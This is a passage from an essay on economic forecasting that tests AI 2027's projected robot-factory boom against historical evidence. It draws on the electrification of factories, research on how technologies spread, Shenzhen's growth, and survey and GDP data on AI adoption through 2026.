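- American manufacturing had $5.4 trillion of physical capital in 2022 and produced $2.6 trillion of value (the published note has billions, an obvious slip). Capital at that rate takes about two years to produce its own value. Working day and night and having better managers would shorten this, though building the factories would take time.
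- A $100,000 humanoid that worked day and night, and was twice as productive as an average labourer, would earn back its price in about five months. But that price covers only a small part of the cost of a factory that lasts ten years. If robots doubled every year, each new factory would have to pay for itself within a year, so the factory cost per robot would be ten times higher. Allowing for this and for the time it takes to build factories gives one to two years, and cheaper labour brings it back to about one.

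At the end of the same appendix, Forethought gives a more cautious estimate of the likely doubling time: a few years. The calculation also assumes that owners reinvest everything. A co-author acknowledged in the Forethought discussion that each doubling would take five times as long if people continued to consume 80% of output.

Growth would then speed up as robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the rate doubled after every three, and the first doubling in the number of robots took a year, the first three doublings would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months. The number of robots would rise 512-fold in just over five years. But a build-up that began in mid-2028 would still be in its second doubling by early 2030, when robots in AI 2027's race ending have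 already spread over large parts of the ocean.

The third stage could bring doubling times of days or weeks. Forethought bases this on fruit flies, which can double their numbers in days, and rats, which can do so in about six weeks. Forethought first called these rates an upper limit, but a co-author withdrew the description after a reader pointed out that a superintelligence might improve on evolution. Industry might also double more slowly than flies do, because flies can reproduce without being able to build a steel mill.

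Forethought's figures assume plenty of AI workers as capable as the best people but none more capable, whereas AI 2027 relies partly on superhuman AI. One commenter found the note similar to AI 2027 and asked whether Forethought expected things to go two to four times more slowly than AI 2027 does. A co-author replied that the two views did not seem very different.

### Erdil and Besiroglu on broad automation

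Erdil and Besiroglu also expect explosive growth, but they reject AI 2027's account of how it will happen. They worked at Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu did graduate research in economics, and Erdil studied computer science. Patel interviewed them soon after speaking to Kokotajlo and Alexander, and put several of Kokotajlo's arguments to them.

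Besiroglu compared talk of an intelligence explosion to calling the Industrial Revolution "a horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did changes in farming, transport, law and finance. Thomas Edison had to test many filaments to make a useful light bulb, and then build power stations and lines because homes had no electricity. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to raise growth in a similarly broad way, but much later than 2028, as more computing power, machines and data support one another.

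Besiroglu's estimate of economic growth starts from the price of a chip. An Nvidia H100 costs about $30,000 and may do roughly as much computation as a human brain. If the chip ran software as capable as a person, it could earn $50,000 to $100,000 a year, so it would pay for itself in well under a year. Besiroglu infers from this that the economy might double in about a year. Elsewhere in the interview, Erdil spoke of 30% annual growth, which would double the economy in 2.6 years.

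The chip calculation has the same weakness as Forethought's calculation for humanoids. A buyer can use a chip's price to estimate how soon it will pay for itself, but not how soon its makers could double the number of chip plants. Erdil himself said that doubling or tripling the whole chip supply chain would be very hard. The estimate is therefore better evidence that investors would want to expand quickly than that they could do so.

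Patel asked whether AIs might instead build a Shenzhen of robot factories in the desert, much like AI 2027's zones. Erdil found this more plausible than AI improving itself through software alone, but still thought it an inefficient way to grow, because chipmakers depend on materials from around the world and AI developers need data from widespread use of their products. He conceded that a self-sustaining robot economy could be much smaller than the world economy, though probably not as small as one city. He and Besiroglu expect AIs to work within existing markets and supply chains, so that growth differs mainly between countries with different regulations.

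This disagreement depends partly on whether AI research can advance much faster than other industries. Besiroglu thinks AI progress requires more computing power for experiments as well as more thinking, which ties it to the growth of the wider economy. But when Patel asked him to assume that AI reached human level in 2027, he called the chance of a leap through software alone "quite high". Reaching human level that early would mean it had taken relatively little computing power, and better software might then take AI much further on the same chips.

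## How long earlier technologies took to spread

If AI changes industry mainly through existing firms, as Erdil and Besiroglu expect, the speed of change depends on how quickly those firms reorganise around it. Firms took decades to reorganise around steam, electricity and computers. Economists' standard example is electricity, which eventually changed the shape of factories as well as their source of power.

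### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and factories probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the system that electric motors replaced, in which a steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

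The first factories to use electric power replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. Other manufacturers gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft. A few gave every machine its own motor, which was called unit drive. They could then place machines in the order the work was done, run cranes overhead, and put up lighter, single-storey buildings, since the roof no longer had to carry the shafts.

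The new layouts mattered far more than the fuel savings. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a Columbia University professor, summarised manufacturers' reports that electric drive often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machines and workers.

David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, put electricity's share of American factory power in 1919 at just over 50%. The other shares and the totals below come from Devine, and the last two columns are calculated from them.

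| Year | Total drive capacity (million horsepower) | Electric share | Electric | Steam, water and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 9.9 | under 5% | under 0.5 | over 9.3 |
| 1909 | 18.6 | 25% | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| 1919 | 29.4 | just over 50% | about 15 | about 14 |
| 1929 | 43.2 | 78% | 33.7 | 9.5 |

Roughly half of the power capacity that factories added between 1899 and 1909 was still of the older kinds, which declined substantially only in the 1920s. The 1929 figures probably exaggerate the change, because unit drive often needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive to run the same machines.

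Productivity growth sped up just as late. David and Wright report that manufacturing output, relative to the labour and capital used, grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Nearly 40 years after the first factory motor, productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

Paul David, an economic historian, blamed much of the delay in electrifying factories on older plants that still worked. In a passage quoted in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, he wrote that replacing "still serviceable" plants built for steam and water power was unprofitable. Suppose a steam plant costs $90 per unit of output to run, while a new electric plant would cost $60 per unit to run and $40 per unit to build. Replacing the steam plant would raise its owner's cost per unit from $90 to $100. A newcomer has to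 build a plant either way, so if a steam plant also costs $40 per unit to build, the newcomer will choose electricity at $100 over steam at $130.

Factories were slow to electrify partly because of their old plants and partly because electricity from large utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914 to 1917. Wages also rose sharply once the First World War, and then new laws, ended mass immigration from Europe. By the early 1920s an hour of industrial labour cost 50 to 70% more in real terms than a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise. David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to both changes, not to electricity alone.

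A lack of ideas seems to have mattered less. By 1904 most observers expected unit drive to replace other methods for nearly all large machine tools, yet group drive remained a major method through the First World War and still had defenders in 1926. A superintelligence in 1904 could have told manufacturers little about the general direction of change that their own engineers hadn't already told them. It would have achieved more by finding money for new plants and lowering the price of power.

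### Lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, on average. The lag varied a great deal, and newer technologies spread faster than older ones. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, extends the method to 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones. It also finds that lags have shortened, with an average of 41 years across 139 countries.

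In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito measured how fast countries' levels of technology use converged. For a typical technology, the gap between countries shrank by 4% a year, a rate that would halve it in about 17 years. Convergence was three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

These economists were not writing about AI 2027, and their averages are a poor guide to it because they include countries that adopted a technology long after the leaders. Comin and colleagues also find that the same countries tend to rank high for every technology. AI 2027's special economic zones begin in the United States and China, where delays should be much shorter than average. Still, the race ending allows six months for its build-up, about a ninetieth of Comin and Hobijn's 45-year average. Lags have shortened, but so far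 by much too little to close that gap.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former AI researcher, expects AI to take decades to have a noticeable effect on GDP growth or the share of people in work. His post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies (GPTs), such as steam power and electricity, which have uses throughout the economy. He argues that firms needed decades to get large gains from these because they had to reorganise their work and build equipment to go with the new technology. Hanson rejects the argument that AI will be different because it spreads over the internet and understands ordinary language. He says adding economic value takes much more than that.

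Hanson also says he doesn't need to follow the technical details of AI to see this pattern. That is reasonable if AI remains something that firms buy and learn to use, but the main dispute is about whether it will. He does expect transformative AI eventually.

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares technologies by the dates of their breakthrough, first usable product and mass standard. By this measure, AI has so far moved as fast as the personal computer. It took ten years to get from the microprocessor in 1971 to the IBM PC in 1981, and ten years to get from AlexNet, an image-recognition program, in 2012 to ChatGPT in 2022. The paper describes AI's spread at work as fast but not unprecedented, and notes that firms have adopted it later than individual workers, as they did with electricity and the PC.

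### AI as Normal Technology

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute on 15 April 2025. It came out 12 days after AI 2027 but was not a reply to it. By "normal" they mean that AI is comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still consider it important. They expect its economic effects to take decades because progress has to pass through four stages, each with its own limits. The table is based on slides Narayanan presented at a World Bank conference.

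| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | A capable system may still be unreliable |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users have to learn, and errors can be dangerous |
| Adaptation | Software tailored closely to each user | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

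The later stages also slow the earlier ones, because developers learn what to fix by seeing how people use their products. Second Thoughts recounts that AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player after three hours of training. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone, so developers could expand testing only gradually.

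Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns slow adoption most where errors can do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning in decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had seemed accurate in its developer's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

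In a September 2025 guide to their essay "AI as Normal Technology", published in their newsletter of the same name, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared their view directly with AI 2027. They expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. They also argued that an AI able to improve its own design would still face external obstacles. For example, American air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the 20th century, although everyone can see the harm in failing to modernise it. But in a footnote they acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if AI achieved self-improvement.

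They have since become more open to the idea of rapid change in AI itself. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the possibility of self-improvement seriously. They still think that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects on society. In November 2026 they announced a nonprofit, STABL, to study these bottlenecks and how to relieve them.

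Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some people expect superintelligence to cure most diseases quickly, and others reply that clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are the bottleneck, but think the second group should also ask whether drug testing could become faster, perhaps through computer simulation or reformed regulators. This possibility makes the historical lags less fixed than they might seem. AI 2027's special economic zones are an extreme case of such a reform. Kapoor and colleagues favour reforming institutions rather than discarding them, and do not estimate how quickly reform could happen.

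### The AI 2027 team's reply

The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor pay too much attention to cautious institutions, and that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Alexander, a doctor, finds the first figure believable. He and many of his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask whether the AI sees any problems, without waiting for a hospital to approve the practice.

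The sepsis tool is an older kind of AI that a hospital had to buy, connect to its computer systems and train staff to use. According to the AI Futures Project, language models spread faster because they are general and somewhat like people, so a lawyer can consult one much as they would a paralegal.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the number of users shows little about how they use AI. A majority of American doctors used AI in 2024, according to an American Medical Association survey, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The 12% figure is very hard to reconcile with 76% unless the surveys asked different questions or reached different doctors. Even the higher figure would show only that doctors consult AI, since they still make the decision and are responsible for it.

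Both sides are probably right about the groups they describe. Individuals can start using a chatbot in an afternoon, while hospitals and courts change their procedures slowly. Neither group closely resembles a gearbox factory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), reported use of AI in the United States ranged from 18% in the information sector to 1.4% in construction, and construction is the work the zones need first.

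The AI Futures Project concedes that industry has more barriers to adoption, especially where firms must build robots and refit factories, but thinks AI could help overcome them. Its argument for fast adoption depends mainly on AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face little regulation and already use their own newest models. In one survey, 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. The project also expects AI to influence officials and help cut red tape.

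It also disputes the lesson drawn from self-driving cars. It argues that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, the two decades show how inefficiently today's AI learns from data, and future systems could learn much faster. This is a good reply about training time, but a developer would still have to convince regulators and the public that the car was safe, which takes testing even if the car has little left to learn.

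### New factories without old firms

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, calls the disagreement over how quickly advanced AI would spread "the diffusion crux". Those who expect fast adoption think advanced AI could fit itself to each organisation, learn on the job and remove the obstacles to its own use. If so, it might avoid the delays that earlier technologies faced. Others think regulation, legal liability, reorganisation and infrastructure would slow adoption however capable the AI became.

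Studies of diffusion mostly describe people learning to use a tool. AI 2027's superintelligence redesigns factories, raises money for new ones and trains their workers, none of which an electric motor could do. Binder compares AI agents to newly arrived skilled workers. Second Thoughts raises the possibility that new firms, or countries with few rules, would use AI aggressively and outcompete everyone else. AI's effects could then spread even if old firms did not adopt it.

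New plants would avoid the delay that David emphasised, because a factory on empty desert has no old machinery to write off and its builders can arrange it around robots from the start. The history of electrification gives some support for this. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory in Connecticut with workshops in six separate wings, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with shafts and belts. Older plants, including a shoe factory in Maine, were still using electric motors to drive their line shafts in the early 1960s.

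But factories were still adding so much steam power in the 1900s that many new plants must have chosen it. Starting from scratch helps only if the new method is already cheaper and its inputs are available. A zone would need a reliable supply of electricity and robot parts before its better layout helped much.

AI 2027 also starts with existing car plants, so giving up working equipment is again a cost at the beginning. Ordinary manufacturers in the 1900s had no one to buy them out, but OpenBrain is rich enough to solve most of this problem by paying owners more than their plants would earn making cars.

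People would also learn to use new technology faster, since superintelligent managers would already know how to use AI and could coach everyone else. The managers would still have to find the faults in new production lines, as Tesla did with the Model 3, but that is a problem with starting factories rather than persuading firms to change.

AI 2027's special economic zones could grow for a while without selling anything to households, because they would mainly build more capacity. During that time they would depend on investors and governments to pay outside suppliers. Slow adoption would matter more once the zones tried to sell to hospitals, schools or families, who could refuse a cheap robot because they did not trust it. Slow adoption would therefore hold back the scenario's "stratospheric" GDP growth more than its output of robots.

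Suppliers are a more serious obstacle because the zones depend on them most at the start. A reducer maker outside the zones has a working plant, other customers and its own managers. An AI could help it produce more, but the owners would first have to let the AI see their orders and change their methods. They might also hesitate to expand for a boom that could end. OpenBrain could pay in advance, guarantee future orders or buy the company. Each would shorten the delay, but OpenBrain would have to negotiate with many firms, and some would hold out for a better price. Superintelligences could conduct thousands of negotiations at once, but the people on the other side would take as long as usual to decide.

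Regulators would also keep much of their influence. A government can suspend its rules inside a zone, but parts still arrive through ports and along public roads, and the mines and mills that supply the zone remain under ordinary law. AI may help officials draft documents faster without giving them the power to skip a hearing or a safety inspection. A determined government could change those requirements too, but it would have to change them for suppliers' sites as well as the zones, and for sites abroad it would need another government to agree.

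## AI's measured effect on the economy since 2025

By late 2026, about a quarter of American businesses used AI, mostly for office work, and AI's clearest effect on economic growth came from building and equipping data centres. This AI was well short of superintelligence. In AI 2027, AI starts taking some jobs in late 2026, but the robot boom begins only in 2028, so both the scenario and its critics' views imply no such boom yet. The figures are more useful for checking whether AI companies have grown as fast as in the scenario, and how readily ordinary firms adopt the AI they can already buy.

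### The scenario's markers for 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider their forecasts up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because the earlier forecasts mostly extend existing trends. In their scenario for 2026, $1 trillion of AI computers are in use worldwide, with a peak power demand of 38 gigawatts. AI uses 2.5% of American power capacity, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in revenue, and the stock market rises 30%.

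Revenue has kept up with the scenario. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Lifland and Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate. By the end of 2026, the scenario's leading company has annualised revenue of $55 billion, which may seem to conflict with the $35 billion above. But if annualised revenue grew steadily from $18 billion to $55 billion during the year, the company would actually collect about

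(55 − 18) / ln(55 / 18) ≈ $33 billion

A commenter on Second Thoughts, apparently one of the graders, later wrote that revenue had moved even further ahead of the scenario since the grading. But $55 billion is only about 0.05% of world output, so an AI company could pass this marker with almost no visible effect on economic growth.

OpenAI's market value reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario, though the same comment suggests that valuations have since roughly caught up. AI 2027 does not name the index for its 30% stock market rise, so the result would depend on which index a grader chose.

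The markers for capital and power are harder to check because companies and governments usually publish different quantities from the ones AI 2027 uses. AI 2027 labels its $1 trillion figure "capex", but defines it as the cost of owning all the AI computers in use. In their filings, companies report capital spending for a single year, including spending on buildings and on equipment that is not yet running. Suppose a company buys $60 billion of AI computers one year and $100 billion the next, and is running all of the first batch and three-quarters of the second. It would report $100 billion for the second year, but the computers in use would have cost $135 billion.

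The 2.5% is AI's share of American generating capacity, whereas electricity statistics often give shares of consumption. If AI drew the scenario's 33 gigawatts constantly, it would account for 6 or 7% of the country's average demand. The 33 gigawatts would also be 87% of the power used by AI worldwide. AI 2027 gives China about 12% of AI computing power, which leaves very little for other countries, so the American share may be too high. In February 2026 the graders judged that growth in computing power was mostly on pace, except perhaps for the largest training run, which is indirect evidence that the markers for capital and electric power were not far off.

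AI Futures Project estimated that progress on quantitative measures had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. It averaged the results by category so that computing power would not dominate. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's speed, the takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

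Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own forecasts and may have been too generous, but they published each prediction with its result and marked themselves down on several. For example, they predicted a score of 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5%. AI 2027 makes no predictions about robot production for 2025 or 2026, so the grades don't test the industrial part of the scenario.

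### Growth and AI investment

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Output rose by about 1.1% over the three months, which would compound to 4.3% over a year. Growth has varied a great deal since AI 2027 appeared. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, puts it at 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth. At a steady 4.3% a year, the economy would double in 16 to 17 years.

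In October, the US government estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%, which it later revised upwards. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton compared the October estimate with the average of 3.1% since 1947. Such growth is healthy, but the United States has often grown this fast without AI.

Investment has grown much faster than the economy as a whole. Business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter, according to the October figures in Wiseman (2026), *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*. The rate was 37.4% for computers and other information-processing equipment, 9.6% for software, and 7.5% for research and development. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, calls the rise in business investment the fastest since 2020.

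But much of the spending went on imported equipment, so Hamilton judged that AI investment's net contribution to GDP was smaller. GDP counts only what a country produces, so when an American company buys a foreign chip, statisticians add the purchase to investment and subtract it as an import. They calculate how much a kind of spending adds to growth before this subtraction by multiplying its share of GDP by its growth rate.

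If computers and similar equipment made up 2% of GDP, their growth rate of 37.4% would add about 0.75 percentage points to GDP growth. If three-quarters of the additional equipment came from abroad, their net contribution would be less than 0.2 points. These shares are illustrative, but they show how a very large investment boom can account for a small part of growth. Consumer spending, a much larger part of the economy, grew at a rate of 3.8%. Hamilton attributed most of the change from the previous quarter to inventories, the goods that firms had produced but not yet sold.

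All of these figures measure investment in AI. Building a data centre raises GDP even if nobody benefits from the AI it runs. To find the benefits of using AI, economists look at productivity, which could rise later, or at firms that own no data centres.

The boom may also be taking resources from other kinds of building. Housing investment fell at a rate of 3.3% in the third quarter. Rainey attributes this to data centres displacing home building, while Wiseman blames high mortgage rates, and both could be right. The special economic zones in AI 2027 would also need builders and materials while AI companies were still building data centres.

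### How many businesses use AI

The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks from a sample of about 1.2 million. It has changed its question about AI twice. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives the wording of all three versions.

| What the question asks about | Period | Businesses answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to November 2025 | 3.7%, rising to about 10% |
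| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3%, rising to 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly called AI, in any business function | Since 19 October 2026 | 24.2%, then 25.0% |

The third version follows an executive order that renamed AI for official purposes. It is unrelated to superintelligence as AI 2027 defines it, and a business that uses an ordinary chatbot should still answer yes.

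The first change of wording makes adoption seem to jump in late 2025, because a firm that used AI only to draft emails could now answer yes. The figures under the second version are a better guide to growth. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (2026), which tracks the Census results, shows that they rose by a little over seven percentage points in less than 11 months. At that rate, half of American businesses would use AI by about the end of 2029. Businesses have also become better at predicting their own adoption. According to a government working paper reported by TechInformed, just over 20% expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

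Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024. The measure covers businesses that used AI technologies "to conduct their business", according to BTA's *8.55% of Bulgarian Enterprises with 10 or More Employees Use AI* (2026). The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports that national figures ranged from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. The most common use was analysing written language. Growth has been faster in Finland, where Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026) reports a rise of 17 percentage points in a year.

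More people use AI than these surveys of businesses might suggest. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025:

- 18% of businesses used AI, according to the Census Bureau;
- 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, according to a survey of individuals, though only 12% used it daily;
- 78% of workers were at firms that used AI, according to a survey of executives.

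Allen thinks the largest reason for the differences is whom each survey counts. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, and each counts as much in the Census figure as a firm with 10,000. Less than 1% of firms have at least 250 employees, but they employ 56% of workers and use AI more.

Firm size explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) weighted the Census answers by employment, which raised the share from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Allen suggests several other reasons. Businesses may think the Census question refers only to substantial use, and executives may know more about what their firms do, or feel pressure to report that they are using AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payment records and reports that more than half of businesses paid for an AI product or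 service in September 2026, though these records don't show how much employees use it.

*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 64% of firms using AI in the Census survey said they had changed nothing about their business to use it. About 15% had created new ways of working, another 15% had trained staff, and just over 1% had hired someone with AI skills. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of adopters used AI in at most three business functions, such as marketing or human resources. This makes the speed of adoption a weaker precedent for AI 2027, because a firm can start using a chatbot without reorganising, whereas factories had to reorganise to get most of the benefit from electric motors.

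### Productivity and jobs

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69% of their firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had had no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds regularly used AI themselves, though average use was only an hour and a half a week.

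The executives expected more from the next three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%. Their productivity forecast equals a little under half a percentage point a year, close to Cowen's guess for economic growth. The three-year total is more than twice what Acemoglu expects over a decade, although his figure is for total factor productivity. Employees at similar firms, however, expected AI to increase employment by 0.5%.

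*The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026), a study for the business association Eurochambres, found that higher AI adoption went with higher output per worker. The link was strongest for image recognition and the automation of business processes. The study used a fixed-effects regression, which removes differences that stay the same over time, such as one country's long-standing lead over another, but not everything that changes. For example, a sector that is already improving may have more money to spend on AI, so the result does not show that AI caused the higher productivity.

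The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses directly how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months.

| Effect on total employment | December 2023 to February 2024 | November 2025 to February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

Tabarrok, an economist at George Mason University, considers this unusually direct evidence from a very large sample. He found much the same result when he weighted the answers by employment. About 117,000 businesses responded to the second survey, though that was only around 10% of those asked. The question measures how many businesses changed their employment, not how many jobs they added or cut. It would miss jobs lost when a firm closed because its competitors used AI better, and managers may not count a job they never advertised as a reduction caused by AI.

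Some early signs point to larger effects. Among firms where AI had taken over tasks from employees, the share that described the number of tasks as large rose from 2.4% to 7.1% between the two surveys. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms were more likely to report a fall in employment if they used AI in more functions or invested more in changing their operations. After controlling for those two factors, they found no significant link between letting workers use AI for individual tasks and a fall in employment. If that pattern holds, AI could affect employment more as firms move beyond chatbots and start to reorganise.

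In AI 2027, AI has taken some jobs and created others by late 2026, and the market for junior software engineers is in turmoil. The Census survey's nearly even split between increases and decreases fits the first prediction, although the effects so far are small. The survey provides little evidence about the market for junior software engineers, but it shows more change in the information sector, which includes software publishers, than in any other.

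### Software, construction and manufacturing

Programmers at AI companies report large gains from AI. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median answer was that AI had doubled their coding speed, according to the AI Futures Project. The gain for AI research as a whole would be much smaller, because researchers also have to wait for computing power. Self-reports can also be wrong. A randomised trial by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use AI, though the tools dated from early 2025. Among firms using generative AI in the Census survey, only 13% named coding as one of their main uses, while 85% named writing or editing documents and email.

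Adoption also varies widely between sectors. In spring 2026, 39.7% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with 19.8% of all businesses and about 14% of retailers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Allen's figures imply that about 12% of manufacturers were using AI at the end of 2025, and that around 40% of people working in manufacturing used generative AI for their jobs, up from 25% a year earlier. Many of these workers probably work in offices, or use chatbots without their firm having formally adopted AI.

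Bonney and colleagues found that businesses most commonly used AI in sales and marketing, at 52% of adopters, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common uses. A robot factory depends mainly on those last three functions. Language models are much better suited to writing an advertisement than to fitting a gearbox, so low use in production partly reflects the technology's limits. It is therefore weaker evidence of how manufacturers would respond to an AI that could run the whole production line.

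The same is true of construction. NAHB's *AI's Impact on Residential Construction Is Smaller Than You Might Think* (2026), from the American home builders' association, reports that current AI affects frontline building work less than it affects other occupations. Loria's *AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (2026) describes a survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group that found AI had caused no significant staff cuts.

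This contrast is consistent with both AI 2027, in which AI transforms research long before it transforms factories, and the view that physical industries will change slowly. Their predictions would differ only once AI could do most of the physical work or direct people through it effectively.

American spending on data-centre construction jumped in October 2026, while spending on factory construction fell (Obando, 2026, *Construction spending spiked on data centers in October, fell for manufacturing*). Ken Simonson, chief economist of the Associated General Contractors of America, said that other projects were being held back despite the demand for data centres and power. One month's fall in factory spending does not rule out a boom in 2028, but factories opening early that year would normally have to be under construction well before then. If they are not, AI 2027's robot build-up would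 have to rely even more on converting existing plants.

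## Permits, power connections and special economic zones

A factory that opens in early 2028 needs permission to build, a supply of electricity and a contractor. AI 2027 addresses permission only briefly, stating that "red tape is waived" inside its special economic zones. Critics can doubt that waiving rules leads to output, and that an American president could waive enough of them.

### Shenzhen

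China turned Shenzhen, then a fishing and farming area beside Hong Kong, into a special economic zone in August 1980. It became the most successful zone on record. UN-Habitat's *Story of Shenzhen* (2019) puts the city's average growth at 22.4% a year from 1979 to 2017. *How Do SEZs and Industrial Clusters Drive China's Rapid Development?*, part of a World Bank book, gives higher figures for the early years, and Shenzhen Government Online gives a much lower one for recent years. The doubling times below are calculated from these rates.

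| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–1984 | 58% | 1.5 years |
| 1980–2007, industry only | 37.8% | 2.2 years |
| 1980–2008 | 26.9% | 2.9 years |
| 1979–2017 | 22.4% | 3.4 years |
| 2020–2024 | 5.5% | 13 years |

Even in its best years, Shenzhen grew more slowly than AI 2027's zones, which double in less than a year. It also started from a very small base, with 174 factories in 1978 and a whole economy that produced about $40 million in 1980. Its industry took nine years to add its first 10 billion yuan of yearly output (about $1.5 billion), and another seven to add the next 100 billion. So Shenzhen grew quickly from the start but became a large industrial centre only in its second decade.

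Human managers in Shenzhen achieved a doubling time of 18 months with 1980s technology. If superintelligence made them five times as fast, that would fall to under four months. But Shenzhen's growth also depended on Hong Kong firms looking for somewhere cheaper to put their factories, millions of young people moving in from the rest of China, and government spending on roads, water, power and ports. In 1981 Shenzhen received half of China's foreign direct investment.

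Shenzhen's special rules mattered more than they would in America, because the rest of China had a planned economy. Shenzhen let builders compete for contracts, relaxed price controls, let companies dismiss workers and introduced 24-hour approval of applications. American firms already have all of these except the fast approvals. AI 2027's zones would do the opposite and put a central planner in charge, though one with far better information than Beijing had.

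The same privileges did not work everywhere. Shantou became a special economic zone at the same time as Shenzhen, but its economy grew by 9% a year from 1980 to 1984, slightly less than China's as a whole.

### How often zones outgrow their countries

Most zones have done no better than Shantou. *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries* (Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong, 2019) studied 346 zones in 22 countries, nearly all of them developing, from 2007 to 2012. Because few zones publish reliable output figures, it used satellite records of light at night and compared the change in each zone with the change in its country.

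Only 65 of the zones, or 19%, grew considerably faster than their country. About a quarter grew considerably more slowly, and the rest roughly kept pace. The median zone's light increased by 2.8% over the five years.

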